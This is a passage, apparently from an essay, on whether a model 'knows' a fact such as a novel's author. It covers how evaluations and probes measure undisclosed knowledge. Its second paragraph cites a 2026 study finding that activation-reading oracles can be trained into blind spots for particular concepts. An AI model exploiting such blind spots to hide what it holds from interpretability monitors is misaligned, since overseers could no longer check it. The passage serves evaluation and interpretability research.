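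The choice of words also affects what a test of outputs measures. Under a quiz that marks single answers, the model would count as not knowing who wrote the novel. That result is right for a reader who only wants the author's name, but it could mislead someone checking whether a model holds private or dangerous information, such as a home address. Gekhman and colleagues warn that information a model has not disclosed may surface unexpectedly. Reasoning, a different prompt, further training, or a person with a probe and a list of likely answers might bring it out. An evaluator can avoid the dispute about "know" by reporting separately how the model does on open questions, on suggested answers and under a probe.

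If a newspaper reported that the model "knew" the author all along, readers would assume that it could have given the right name, and perhaps that it should have. If the model also rejects "Ancona" when someone suggests it, the only evidence for the report is the reading of an instrument that researchers built and trained. Such instruments can also miss information. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) studies language models that answer questions about another model's activations, and finds that training can give them blind spots for particular concepts. So "the model did not know" could be equally misleading if it meant only that the instrument detected nothing. Until someone shows that the model can use the name in a task of its own, it is more accurate to say that researchers could identify the author from its activations.
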